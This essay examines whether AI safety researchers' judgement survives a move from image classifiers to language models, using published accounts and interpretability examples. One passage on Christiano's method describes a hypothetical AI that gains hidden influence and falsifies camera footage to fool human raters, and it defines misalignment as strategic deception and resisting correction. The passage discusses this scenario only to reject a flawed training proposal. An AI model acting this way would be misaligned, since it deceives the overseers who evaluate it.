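# Whether research taste in AI safety survives a change of model architecture

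## What research taste is, and what changes when the model does

Research taste is the judgement that guides a researcher's open-ended decisions, such as which problem to work on and whether to believe a result. Every science relies on it. AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing things their makers did not intend. It relies heavily on taste because much of the work concerns risks from systems that nobody has built yet, and experiments seldom settle questions about those risks. Several researchers in the field developed their taste on one kind of system and then moved to another.

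A researcher has spent years studying image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a label such as "beagle". She knows which oddities inside them are worth a week's study and roughly how large a difference between two runs must be to mean anything, and she has learned to distrust certain attractive visualizations. A colleague now gives her a paper on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, and asks whether the result is real and whether their group should spend six months on it. Some of what she knows still applies, but it is hard to say which part, or whether she could tell.

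### Two definitions and three parts

Some researchers define taste more broadly than others. Chris Olah, who studied image classifiers before he turned to language models, defines it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. He describes the piece as a rough note that he might not stand by. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a broader definition. In his view, researchers use taste whenever they face an ambiguous decision in a project, such as which problem to work on, which anomaly to pursue, or whether an experiment will convince anyone. He counts both gut feeling and explicit frameworks for reasoning as part of taste.

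Whether taste survives depends partly on how it is defined. Suppose the image researcher still asks good questions about language models but misreads the graphs. Her taste has survived by Olah's definition, but she has lost much of it by Nanda's. Nanda's definition also makes some loss nearly certain when a researcher changes architecture, because the frameworks he lists for interpretability include facts about how one type of network works. But he defines taste so broadly because he sees good judgement as a fairly general skill, in which progress on one facet helps the others, and a general skill should carry over to a new architecture.

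Sorting the decisions that Nanda has in mind gives three parts. Choice of problem, which is the whole of Olah's definition, says which questions are worth months of work. Choice of experiment says what to try next and which oddities to follow up. Judgement of evidence says which results to trust and what could be misleading the researcher. (Nanda adds a sense for how to present one's results, which matters less for this question.)

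Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, make nearly the same distinctions, and their results give a reason to keep the parts separate. They gave AI models and 24 human experts the same machine-learning problems. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the reports, while a separate program wrote and ran the code, with a budget of 40 hours on one processor. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied from run to run, and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.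 A model can evidently experiment efficiently and still judge evidence poorly, at least where a quick, clean score shows it how well it is doing. The study did not test choice of problem, because the problems were assigned.

It is less clear what would count as taste surviving. One could check whether a researcher's choices match what her field later does. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether language models anticipate human researchers' later choices, defines taste in this descriptive way but cautions that a close match does not by itself imply quality. A researcher who keeps working on a question that everyone else has dropped would score badly on such a measure and might still be right.

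Having experts grade a researcher's choices is no simpler. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. This estimate reached 77% only after the researchers had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the confident judgements with a wide gap in score. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Because experts disagree this much, it is probably better to compare what a researcher expected of the new systems with what later work found.

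### What a researcher can look at and what she can change

The three kinds of system that matter for this question are all neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum (in many networks, only if it is positive). Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little to improve the network's outputs. A network's architecture is the way its computations are laid out.

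A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner also responds to it in the opposite corner. InceptionV1, a much-studied example, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that people can understand such a network piece by piece. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Features and the weights that connect them form a circuit. One circuit builds a curve detector out of cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an earlier detector and the later one form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve.

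Someone who studies an image classifier can check a guess like this in many ways. She can use feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a neuron fires strongly, and look at the resulting picture. She can collect photographs that make the neuron fire, or draw her own curves and rotate them. She can also read the weights, or set them by hand and see whether the rebuilt circuit acts like the original, as Olah and colleagues did for curves. This approach is harder to apply to neurons that have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle. Olah and colleagues proposed that a network fits in extra features by spreading them over neurons that mainly detect other things, which they called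 superposition.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment such as a game. The term describes how the agent is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) analysed five agents, including one transformer variant. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* is a convolutional network. It plays CoinRun, a platform game where a figure must dodge saws and enemies to reach a coin. At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a probability for each of nine actions. It also outputs a value, which estimates its chance of reaching the coin, with later success counting slightly less.

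A researcher studying an agent can follow its behavior over time as well as its response to a single image. The CoinRun team traced a one-step jump in the agent's value estimate, from 95% to 98%, to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin. The team could also alter the game, for instance by making the saws invisible, and edit the network's weights.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer takes its input from these numbers and adds its result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads, which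 copy information from one position in the text to another. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

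The researcher can display which positions a head draws on, multiply weights together to find how one layer affects a distant one, or remove certain contributions and measure how much worse the predictions get. She can also feed the model any text. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help, and the heads still found the repeats. But two habits from image work no longer apply. She can't improve an input by small steps, as she could by making a pixel slightly brighter, because tokens are discrete. She also can't assume that a single coordinate of the residual stream stands for anything, since rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

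### What else changes along with the layout

Researchers treat these systems as distinct. When Nanda listed open problems about reinforcement-learning agents in *200 COP in MI*, he warned that his expertise was in language models and that his views on agents were fairly uninformed. It is harder to say what makes the systems distinct, because several things change at once. Between InceptionV1 and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the architecture changes from filters to attention, the data from labelled photographs to text, and the training task from naming what a picture shows to predicting the next token. GPT-3 is also far larger, with 96 layers.

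The system's abilities also change. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, whereas people keep discovering new abilities in a large language model years after its training, as Elhage and colleagues point out. This mostly affects the choice of problem, because a researcher can no longer list in advance the behaviours that need explaining.

If the image researcher's judgement then fails, any of these changes could be responsible. One way to separate them is to change the arrangement of layers but keep the same kind of data. Olah and colleagues examined four convolutional image classifiers with different arrangements of layers (InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network) and found curve detectors in all of them. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only a couple of simple features.

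The opposite comparison keeps the layout convolutional and changes the data and the training. *Understanding RL Vision* applied feature visualisation to the CoinRun agent and got "featureless clouds of color" everywhere beyond the first layer. Penalising extreme colours, trying other objectives, adding noise to the images and retraining the agent on randomly generated artwork did not noticeably help. The agent's network, with five convolutional layers, is also much shallower than InceptionV1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data and training.

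Another experiment in *Understanding RL Vision* comes closer to isolating one cause. The team varied only the number of game levels used to train the agent, keeping the architecture and training method the same, and two researchers rated how many of its features they could interpret. Averaged over both raters and two training runs, the share was 20% with 100 levels and about 84% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective, the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at, and the team considers the results primarily illustrative. In this experiment, most of the network's interpretability depended on the variety of its training data. The suggested explanation is that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, so training doesn't favour features that generalise.

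A researcher whose instincts fail on a transformer may blame attention heads for a difference caused by the data or the model's size. She may also trust her instincts too much if they seem to survive the move to a new system. They may have worked only because that system happened to resemble the old one in the way that mattered, and the next system may not.

### Taste, techniques and findings

Taste is easy to confuse with a researcher's techniques and findings. A technique survives a change of architecture if it still gives usable answers on the new system, and a finding survives if it is also true of the new system. Taste survives if the researcher still makes good decisions, which can happen even when her techniques fail and her findings turn out to hold only for the old system.

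One technique for studying image networks still worked on an agent trained to play the game CoinRun, but an earlier finding did not hold. The team collected the images that most strongly activated parts of the agent's network, and could then label directions that responded to coins, saws and the ends of platforms. However, the simple features familiar from networks trained on photographs did not reappear. The early layers seemed to hold mostly memorised combinations of colour, which were enough to pick out the few patterns in the game.

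The finding about induction heads carried over to larger models better than the technique behind it. Elhage and colleagues reported that large language models form many of these heads, built in the same way as in small models. But the algebra that explained the small models covers only a minor portion of a large one, because MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and the team had little success finding neurons there that they could interpret.

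Research taste can also remain useful when a technique no longer works. Olah and colleagues had set the standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when somebody edits the weights. The CoinRun team could not use feature visualisation, but they held their own explanation to that standard. They edited the weights to blind the agent to saws, and the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edited agent must still have been detecting saws by some other route, so the explanation was correct but incomplete.

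## How researchers say taste is formed

The CoinRun team tested its explanation by editing the network, even though its initial technique had failed. A habit like that might come from years of work on one kind of network, from a supervisor, or from a general sense of what a good explanation should be able to do. How likely it is to survive a change of architecture depends on its source. Several AI safety researchers have written about how they and their students acquired their taste, mostly as advice to newcomers. They seldom discuss what happens when the systems change, but their accounts of what they learned, and on which systems, give some indication.

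### Intuition as a trained network

Nanda (2025) argues in *My Research Process* that taste is a learned skill, not an innate one. He compares learning it to training a neural network. A new researcher's intuition starts out poor and improves as she sees more examples of research ideas and how they turned out. Her own projects supply these examples slowly. A mentor's verdicts and published papers supply them faster, though papers over-represent ideas that worked. Nanda also recommends learning more from each example, for instance by predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it.

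A network can do well on inputs that resemble its training examples and fail on others without warning. If intuition works the same way, a feel for image classifiers is reliable on language models only where success depends on the same things, and the researcher might not notice when it stops being reliable. Nanda does not draw this conclusion from the comparison. He describes his own intuition as excitement at unexpected structure, or as a sense of instability when an experiment leaves other explanations open, and these feelings could be just as strong on a system where they no longer indicate anything.

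Intuition is one of four ingredients in Nanda's account. Another is a conceptual framework, the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher reason about why an experiment should work. For interpretability, his list includes the mechanics of transformers, key ideas such as superposition, common techniques and what each can reveal, and background subjects such as linear algebra. A researcher coming from image classifiers such as InceptionV1 could still use her knowledge of linear algebra and superposition, which was already part of the work on convolutional networks. She would have to learn about tokens and the residual stream from the beginning, because InceptionV1 has neither.

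The remaining ingredients are a strategic picture and conviction. The strategic picture covers which problems matter and what other people have tried. Nanda's starts from the aim of making artificial general intelligence safe, which isn't specific to any architecture. Conviction is the belief in a direction that keeps a researcher going through setbacks. Nanda warns that people generally become confident long before their intuitions are correct, and that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail helps. A researcher who changes systems may keep the confidence she gained on the old one even though she hasn't yet tested her ideas on the new one.

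Nanda expects tactical judgement to develop faster than strategic judgement because the feedback comes sooner. A researcher can learn within minutes or days whether she designed an experiment well, but may wait months or years to learn whether she chose a good problem. After a change of architecture, she would therefore probably relearn how to choose experiments first. Feedback speed affects how quickly she can relearn each skill, but not how much of it she loses in the change. Her judgement about which problems to choose might take years to rebuild, but the change might also leave most of it intact.

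It is harder to say whether judgement of evidence gets quick or slow feedback. Nanda counts interpreting a single plot among the skills with quick feedback. But in another post in the same series, he observes that researchers who lack scepticism don't notice the lack, and he estimates that it makes at least half of papers basically useless. A researcher can misread a plot in a minute and not find out until somebody runs the experiment that exposes the mistake.

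Nanda says that research taste often translates poorly from other fields, or brings counter-productive habits with it. He gives no example there, but his own history may be one. He used to be a pure mathematician, and he writes that he struggled to act when he could not know the right next step. A mathematician's demand for certainty would slow down an experimental project. But his remark is about newcomers from other fields, so it may apply less to someone who moves from image classifiers to language models and stays within machine learning.

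*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a group of researchers argues for more directly useful work, is more optimistic. The group has found that the "skills, tools and tastes" of mechanistic interpretability researchers, who explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, transfer well to important problems outside the classic form of that work. Both this finding and Nanda's warning can be true, because he is describing people who enter the field and the group is describing people who branch out from it. Those who branch out can also change problems while studying the same models. The finding calls for some caution because the group is assessing its own kind of researcher.

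### Mentors and research groups

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah starts from the same problem, that a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on her taste only a few times a year. He suggests that she write a list of ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they still disagree about after reflection. He also suggests that she watch what happens when other people try ideas she had but did not pursue. Olah concedes that this feedback is usually worse than the result of a real project, but says there can be orders of magnitude more of it.

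L Rudolf L, a researcher who interviewed Nanda and several others about research skill, estimates that feedback from a mentor comes about 7,000 times faster than feedback from a big machine-learning experiment. The experiment might take a month to set up and run, while a mentor can probably comment on ten ideas in an hour.

L Rudolf L also explains why slightly better taste matters so much. Suppose a proof takes four steps. A researcher who picks the right move 80% of the time has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting through all four, while one who picks it 60% of the time has about a 13% chance. If a researcher's judgement fell from 80% to 60% when she changed systems, she would succeed less than a third as often, although no single decision would look much worse than before.

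A mentor can prevent some of these errors, but only if the mentor's experience is relevant. A mentor who learned on image classifiers may give a student working on language models fast feedback about the wrong kind of system. Mentors also disagree, as the safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often did before they discussed their scores. Olah's exercise includes a similar discussion. But researchers who agree can still be wrong, especially if they all learned on the same systems.

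Olah thinks that collaborators and advisers probably influence a researcher's taste heavily. He tells readers to ask how their community's taste has been wrong over the last few years, and suggests that they make the best case they can for a neighbouring school with different taste. When AI systems change, a whole group may keep its old taste without anyone noticing. Group influence also makes it harder to study whether taste survives such a change, because a researcher who joins a new group may quickly adopt its taste, and outsiders will think her own has survived.

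Some researchers who responded to Olah thought mentors did more harm than good. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, said most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and most of his best work had at first seemed useless or uninteresting to everybody. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers to ignore established ones because they have their own agendas, though he joked that this advice could overturn itself.

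Olah replied that Szegedy's view had a lot of truth in it, but he warned about survivorship bias. People whose mentors rightly talked them out of a bad idea have no success story to tell. Olah also suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start. His reply seems right for a field that is changing slowly. Szegedy's complaint has more force just after a new kind of system arrives, because mentors then have the least relevant experience. L Rudolf L suggests that mentoring is most valuable when feedback from experiments is slow or poor, but that can only hold for mentors who know something about the system in question.

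Olah also says that taste requires "research intimacy", which is practical familiarity with the material as well as theoretical knowledge. He recommends that someone interested in a new area help with another person's project or do short projects of their own. None of this advice is specific to one kind of model, but it implies that a researcher who changes systems needs to build this familiarity again, however good her taste was before.

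### Letting experiments decide

Researchers can also cope with unreliable intuition by relying on it less. In January 2023, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, advised newcomers to machine learning to "touch reality" as soon as possible. By this he meant testing a belief with an experiment or, less commonly, expressing it in a formalism detailed enough for proving new theorems.

Conversations in 2022 with people new to AI safety prompted the advice, and he illustrates it with his own failures. Around the start of 2017, he spent a month on a tree-shaped recurrent network, a model that reads text step by step, because it seemed clear to him that language has a tree structure. The software took up most of his time, and the idea turned out to be wrong. He notes that the recurrent parts weren't needed at all and attention was enough. He thinks a few small artificial tasks would have shown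 him the problem much sooner.

Chan also worked on a failed project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI with Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights. He and his colleagues wanted to use that uncertainty to decide which questions a system should ask about human values. Chan had trusted impressive papers by impressive professors, but the project took several months and produced nothing. An engineer at the centre later found that many algorithms of this type, including theirs, often failed on simple distributions in four dimensions.

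Chan recommends first testing whatever is most likely to make a project fail, and replacing difficult parts with stand-ins, such as using people instead of language models in a debate experiment. He meant this advice for machine learning but thought, with less confidence, that it might apply to most research. The value of toy examples, which Chan favoured, clearly depends on the system. Scott Emmons commented that in deep learning, improvements on toy problems often do not carry over to real ones. A researcher can test early on any system, but she still has to learn which simple tests to trust on each one.

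In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic says his criteria for good collaborators apply only to highly experimental work on language models, and he explicitly excludes interpretability. He advises trying the easiest version of an idea first, by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models, and then adding a few worked examples to the prompt. If necessary, the next steps are to sample many answers and keep the best, and then to train the model on examples. He generally treats reinforcement learning as a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

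This sequence would be of little use for the older systems, because InceptionV1 cannot be prompted and the CoinRun agent would not exist without reinforcement learning. Perez acknowledges that the sequence may not fit some work, such as interpretability, but says it still illustrates how to prioritise experiments. The underlying principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible applies to any system, though the order of the steps is specific to language models.

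Some of Perez's advice applies only to certain language models. He writes that a plain language model's probabilities are calibrated, so answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, he no longer trusts the raw probabilities, though he still finds the ranking of possible next words informative. This training does not change the architecture, so a researcher's judgement of evidence can go out of date even when the architecture stays the same.

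Perez also roughly weights what he looks for in a collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, and driving a project's direction counts for 20%, half of which is for deciding which directions are important. The weight on direction is low partly because he often sets the direction himself when he works with junior people. But speed also means that a bad choice of idea wastes less time. Perez observes that the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works, and a researcher who can test one a day will soon reach it. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview with Henry Sleight, he says he doesn't think his intuitions about alignment are particularly strong.

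Someone who works this way stands to lose less when systems change, as long as the new system allows quick tests. Quick tests also make success harder to interpret. If an image researcher moves to language models and does well, her intuitions may have survived, or experiments may have become so quick that she no longer needs her intuitions much.

### When to trust an argument without an experiment

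Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist, gets fast feedback without running experiments by alternating between proposing a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story about how it could go badly wrong. If he finds one, he rejects or revises the proposal. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment no matter what neural networks turn out to learn. An egregiously misaligned AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

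In one proposal, the AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks a plan that they would rate highly. Christiano imagines that the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It then finds a plan that gains influence in ways they cannot see, and uses that influence to make the cameras show a false scene that the raters would like. He does not know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, which for his purposes is enough to reject the proposal.

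Of all these accounts, Christiano's depends least on the kind of model. He sees it as an advantage that his approach might work even if nobody knows what future AI will look like, although his proposals still assume some form of machine learning. But his approach still requires taste, because somebody has to decide whether a story is plausible. Christiano says people learn to judge plausibility by repeatedly making vague stories precise. One of his own stories, about an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms, was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. He then found a less extreme version with the same basic problem.

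One objection is that real networks do not learn such tidy procedures. Christiano replies that an alignment method that fails for simple reasoning will probably fail for complicated reasoning too. This is a better reason to think his choice of problem would survive a change of architecture than to think his judgement of evidence would, because a story can be consistent and still describe something that no trained network would do. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

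Adrià Garriga-Alonso is much more suspicious of theory. The first rule in his *Two rules for good research taste* is to avoid a direction that requires a lot of mathematics and has promise instead of impressive results. The second is that very large numbers exist but infinities do not, so a result that appears only in an infinite limit is usually worthless. He therefore thinks the theory of infinitely wide neural networks probably misses something important about real ones, though he admits that it is the most successful theory of its kind and has had practical uses.

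He drew these rules from years of work that he regrets. When he began his PhD, PILCO was the only successful algorithm for reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a model of its environment. It succeeded because it estimated its own uncertainty, and this drew him to Bayesian machine learning. He worked through nearly every idea in that field and concluded that it would never work. PILCO had been, in his words, "sort of a one-off", and he had let its success on one kind of system decide what he worked on for years.

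Garriga-Alonso states his rules for research in general, but nearly all his examples come from machine learning. He also tells readers to build on technology that already works, which at present means deep learning. A researcher who follows this advice will tend to change systems when everyone else does. The advice helps her less with Christiano's problem, which concerns systems that do not exist yet and so cannot have produced the impressive results Garriga-Alonso asks for.

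Chan and Garriga-Alonso both lost time to Bayesian neural networks, but Chan learned to check other people's claims early, while Garriga-Alonso learned to distrust a class of attractive theories. If taste is built from examples, as Nanda thinks, it also depends on what each researcher concludes from them. Chan's lesson would apply to almost any system, but Garriga-Alonso's would need revising if a theory of the type he distrusts began to predict what large networks do.

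### Three expectations

These accounts support three different expectations about what happens to taste when the architecture changes.

On one view, taste decays when the architecture changes because it consists mostly of patterns learned from one kind of system. Garriga-Alonso describes taste as tacit knowledge that people cannot effectively pass on without direct experience. General habits do not replace this experience. A researcher can remind herself to consider other explanations, but she has to know what a transformer can do to think of the right ones.

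If this view is correct, an image researcher's early expectations about language models should be no better than an able newcomer's. Her mistakes should tend to come from assuming that what was true of image classifiers is also true of language models. All three parts of her taste should get worse and recover only as she spends time on the new models. A run of good decisions before she had that experience would count against this view.

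Some of the advice suggests that taste would survive a change of architecture. Much of it guards against human failings, such as being attached to one's own idea or too respectful of a famous paper. People have these failings whatever network they study, so habits that correct them should remain useful. The facts about a new architecture are easier to acquire than these habits, since a researcher can read about them. L Rudolf L's interviewees also reported that many people are suspicious enough of their own results from the start, or become so after one round of peer review. That would be surprising if this suspicion depended on long experience with one system.

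Researchers with different specialities also give similar advice, but this supports the view less than it seems to, because they did not arrive at the advice independently. Nanda, Chan, Perez and L Rudolf L all recommend the same essay by Jacob Steinhardt on reducing uncertainty quickly. Garriga-Alonso learned the term "research taste" from Olah and gave Chan feedback on a draft. They belong to something close to what Olah calls a research cluster, and they may share its mistakes.

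If taste survives, experienced researchers should choose well soon after they move to a new architecture. Their old techniques may fail, but they should notice this themselves and change course. Researchers who judged well on the old systems should also tend to judge well on the new ones. The clearest evidence against this view would be a false belief that an experienced researcher held for years without testing, until somebody else exposed it.

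**The parts fare differently.** This view would fit almost any outcome unless it specifies which parts should do well. The accounts suggest that researchers' choice of problems should last best when the question concerns what a system does or why that matters, because such a question need not refer to any component of the network. Their choice of experiments should get worse at once, because they can no longer do the same things to the system as easily, but it should recover quickly because feedback takes only days.

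A researcher's judgement of evidence should only partly survive a change of architecture. She would still be suspicious of convenient results, but her knowledge of how a particular system misleads people would no longer apply, and she might not notice for a long time. A typical researcher would choose a good question, run some poor experiments at first, and go on believing a few wrong results well after her experiments had improved. This prediction would be wrong if researchers read the new evidence well from the start but kept working on questions that the new systems had made pointless.

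## Circuits, from image classifiers to language models

Chris Olah's move from image classifiers to language models is a good test of these expectations because he put his views on record at each stage. In March 2020, while at OpenAI, he and his colleagues set out their beliefs about image networks. About a year later, soon after he began studying language models, he told an interviewer what he expected to find in them. In December 2021, he and his new colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, published their framework for transformers. In 2023, he described how the work had gone since.

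Of the six people who wrote the 2020 vision essay, only Olah is among the 25 listed on the 2021 paper. Elhage and colleagues credit him with the framework's foundational ideas and with discovering induction heads. They also say that Neel Nanda greatly improved their thinking about how attention heads combine, and that Catherine Olsson carefully described dozens of neurons and heads. So the case is mainly about one person's taste, and his new colleagues may have supplied some of the judgement that seems to have survived.

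### What Olah believed when he left vision

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview from around March 2021, Olah says he tried other methods before he looked at single neurons. He first used topology to study how networks bend their data, but this worked only on the most trivial systems. He then tried to compress a layer's activity into fewer dimensions, which also did not work well for him. He settled on what he calls an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect.

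The result was the Distill circuits thread, a series of articles published in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020, mostly about the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues based it on three claims, which they described as speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a network, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer (often a single neuron). The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but his claim that cells form in the way crystals do was badly wrong.

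Olah also preferred to work from the bottom up, finding out what a neuron did before deciding what to look for. Many researchers instead guessed that a network represented some property, such as a part of speech, and then tested whether they could predict that property from the network's activity. Olah thought this would miss whatever nobody had guessed. One of his examples was CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. About 5% of its last layer concerned geography, which he said he would never have predicted.

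He distrusted summary statistics for a similar reason. Sets of points can have the same mean and standard deviation but look completely different on a graph. He trusted weights most, because an explanation of a small circuit eventually comes down to arithmetic that anyone can check.

### The curve circuit

One early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When a photograph that makes one of these neurons fire is slowly rotated, that neuron stops firing and the one with the next orientation starts.

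The cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer excite a later curve detector if their orientation is similar to its own, and inhibit it if their orientation is opposite. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

This symmetry saves a lot of work. Suppose each of the two layers had ten curve detectors at evenly spaced angles. A researcher would have 100 grids of weights to study, one for each pair. But if the weights depend only on the angle between the two detectors, she needs to understand only ten, because the other 90 are rotated copies. Olah told 80,000 Hours that symmetry had made the real curve circuit 50 times simpler.

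In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) then tested their understanding by building a replacement network from scratch, based on the main ideas they had found in the weights. Its neurons responded to artificial curves approximately as the originals did, over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for their account of the algorithm, because a mistaken one would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. The account is still incomplete, since Olah and colleagues had found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they could not fully rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else.

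The 50-fold saving also depends on the fact that the same curve can appear at any angle in a picture. Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation, so a researcher who moved to language models could not count on a similar saving.

### How far universality reached

Universality matters most to researchers who change systems, because it determines how much of what they learned about one network will be true of the next. Olah and colleagues thought that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

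By the time of the interview, Olah was inclined to believe the strong version for vision. Networks trained on Places, a dataset of buildings and scenes, formed many of the same early features as networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP's early layers were familiar too, although it was trained on a different task. Olah was most impressed that the weights connecting these features also matched. The later layers differed much more. CLIP had a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name, and Olah had seen nothing like it in earlier image networks.

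All these networks processed images, so curve detectors were useful to each of them. A network that receives only text has no use for a curve detector, so universality gave Olah no reason to expect familiar features in a language model. At most, it suggested that language models would resemble each other, and that what he learned from one would help him with others.

### The forecast of 2021

Olah had only recently started working on language models when the interviewer asked whether his approach would extend to them. He said it was hard to know before anyone had really tried, and that people could reasonably be sceptical until then, but he saw no fundamental reason it should fail. He and his colleagues had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning (roughly, how a model learns from the text in front of it), and this had seemed "quite easy". He declined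 to judge other people's work on language models too confidently because he was "presently an amateur in that space".

He said the transformer's attention heads were very different from anything in convolutional networks, so his team would have to extend the idea of a circuit to include them. He thought the features would be in the MLP layers, because these consist of ordinary neurons like those he already knew.

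Olah worried most about size. The largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the numbers set during training), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 100 billion parameters is two million times as large as that circuit, and even another 50-fold saving would leave a factor of 40,000. Olah hoped to close some of this gap by finding larger structures in networks. A safety researcher might then study only the parts of a model involved in social reasoning, just as a doctor who knows that a problem is in the heart does not have to examine the foot. If necessary, he thought, society could pay a thousand people to inspect important models.

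He also expected stronger models to be easier to interpret in one respect. Weak models seemed to mix many things together, and features often became clearer as models improved. His best evidence was the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent's features became easier to interpret as the number of training levels increased.

Neurons with several unrelated meanings worried him less. He did not know whether they would disappear in very large models, which have more neurons but also more things worth representing. He feared that some features might be spread so thinly "between the neurons" that nobody looking at single neurons would notice them. He put the overall chance of success at more than 50%, but said his optimism was probably a little deluded.

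This forecast is modest and has no date by which the method should have worked, but later work could check some of its claims: that circuits research would succeed on language models, that attention heads would need new ideas, that the features would be in the neurons, and that size was the main obstacle.

### Reading a small transformer

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had no MLP layers, partly to isolate the new problem of attention heads and partly because they had made much less progress with MLP layers.

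The smallest such model has no attention layers either. An embedding matrix, E, turns the current token into a list of numbers, and an unembedding matrix, U, turns that list into a score for each possible next token. The product UE is a large table of which tokens tend to follow which. In larger models this part still helps with pairs that no general rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

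Adding one attention layer with two heads, h₁ and h₂, gives

U(1 + h₁ + h₂)E = UE + Uh₁E + Uh₂E.

The 1 stands for information that passes straight down the residual stream, to which each head adds its output. Multiplying out the bracket leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but replaces a stack of layers with a sum of separate routes from input to output that a researcher can study one at a time. This works because a head's output is a linear function of its input once one fixes which tokens it attends to. It would not work on InceptionV1, where a nonlinear step follows each layer of weights.

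Each route through a head then splits into two tables. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, given the current token. The output-value (OV) circuit determines which next tokens each attended token makes more likely. Suppose the text contains "keep", followed later by "in". A head at "in" can attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". The same head may also help with "keep … at bay". Because the two tables are separate, the head can't help with both phrases without also making "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by reading the weights.

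Multiplying out the matrices was new, but the reason for it came from the vision work. Olah had noticed that researchers often looked at the weights in the first layer of an image network but almost never at those in later layers. He thought this was because they knew the first layer's inputs were amounts of red, green and blue, but did not know what the later neurons meant. In InceptionV1, he had solved this by working out what the neurons at both ends of a weight meant. In an attention-only transformer, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices together until both ends were tokens, which anyone can read.

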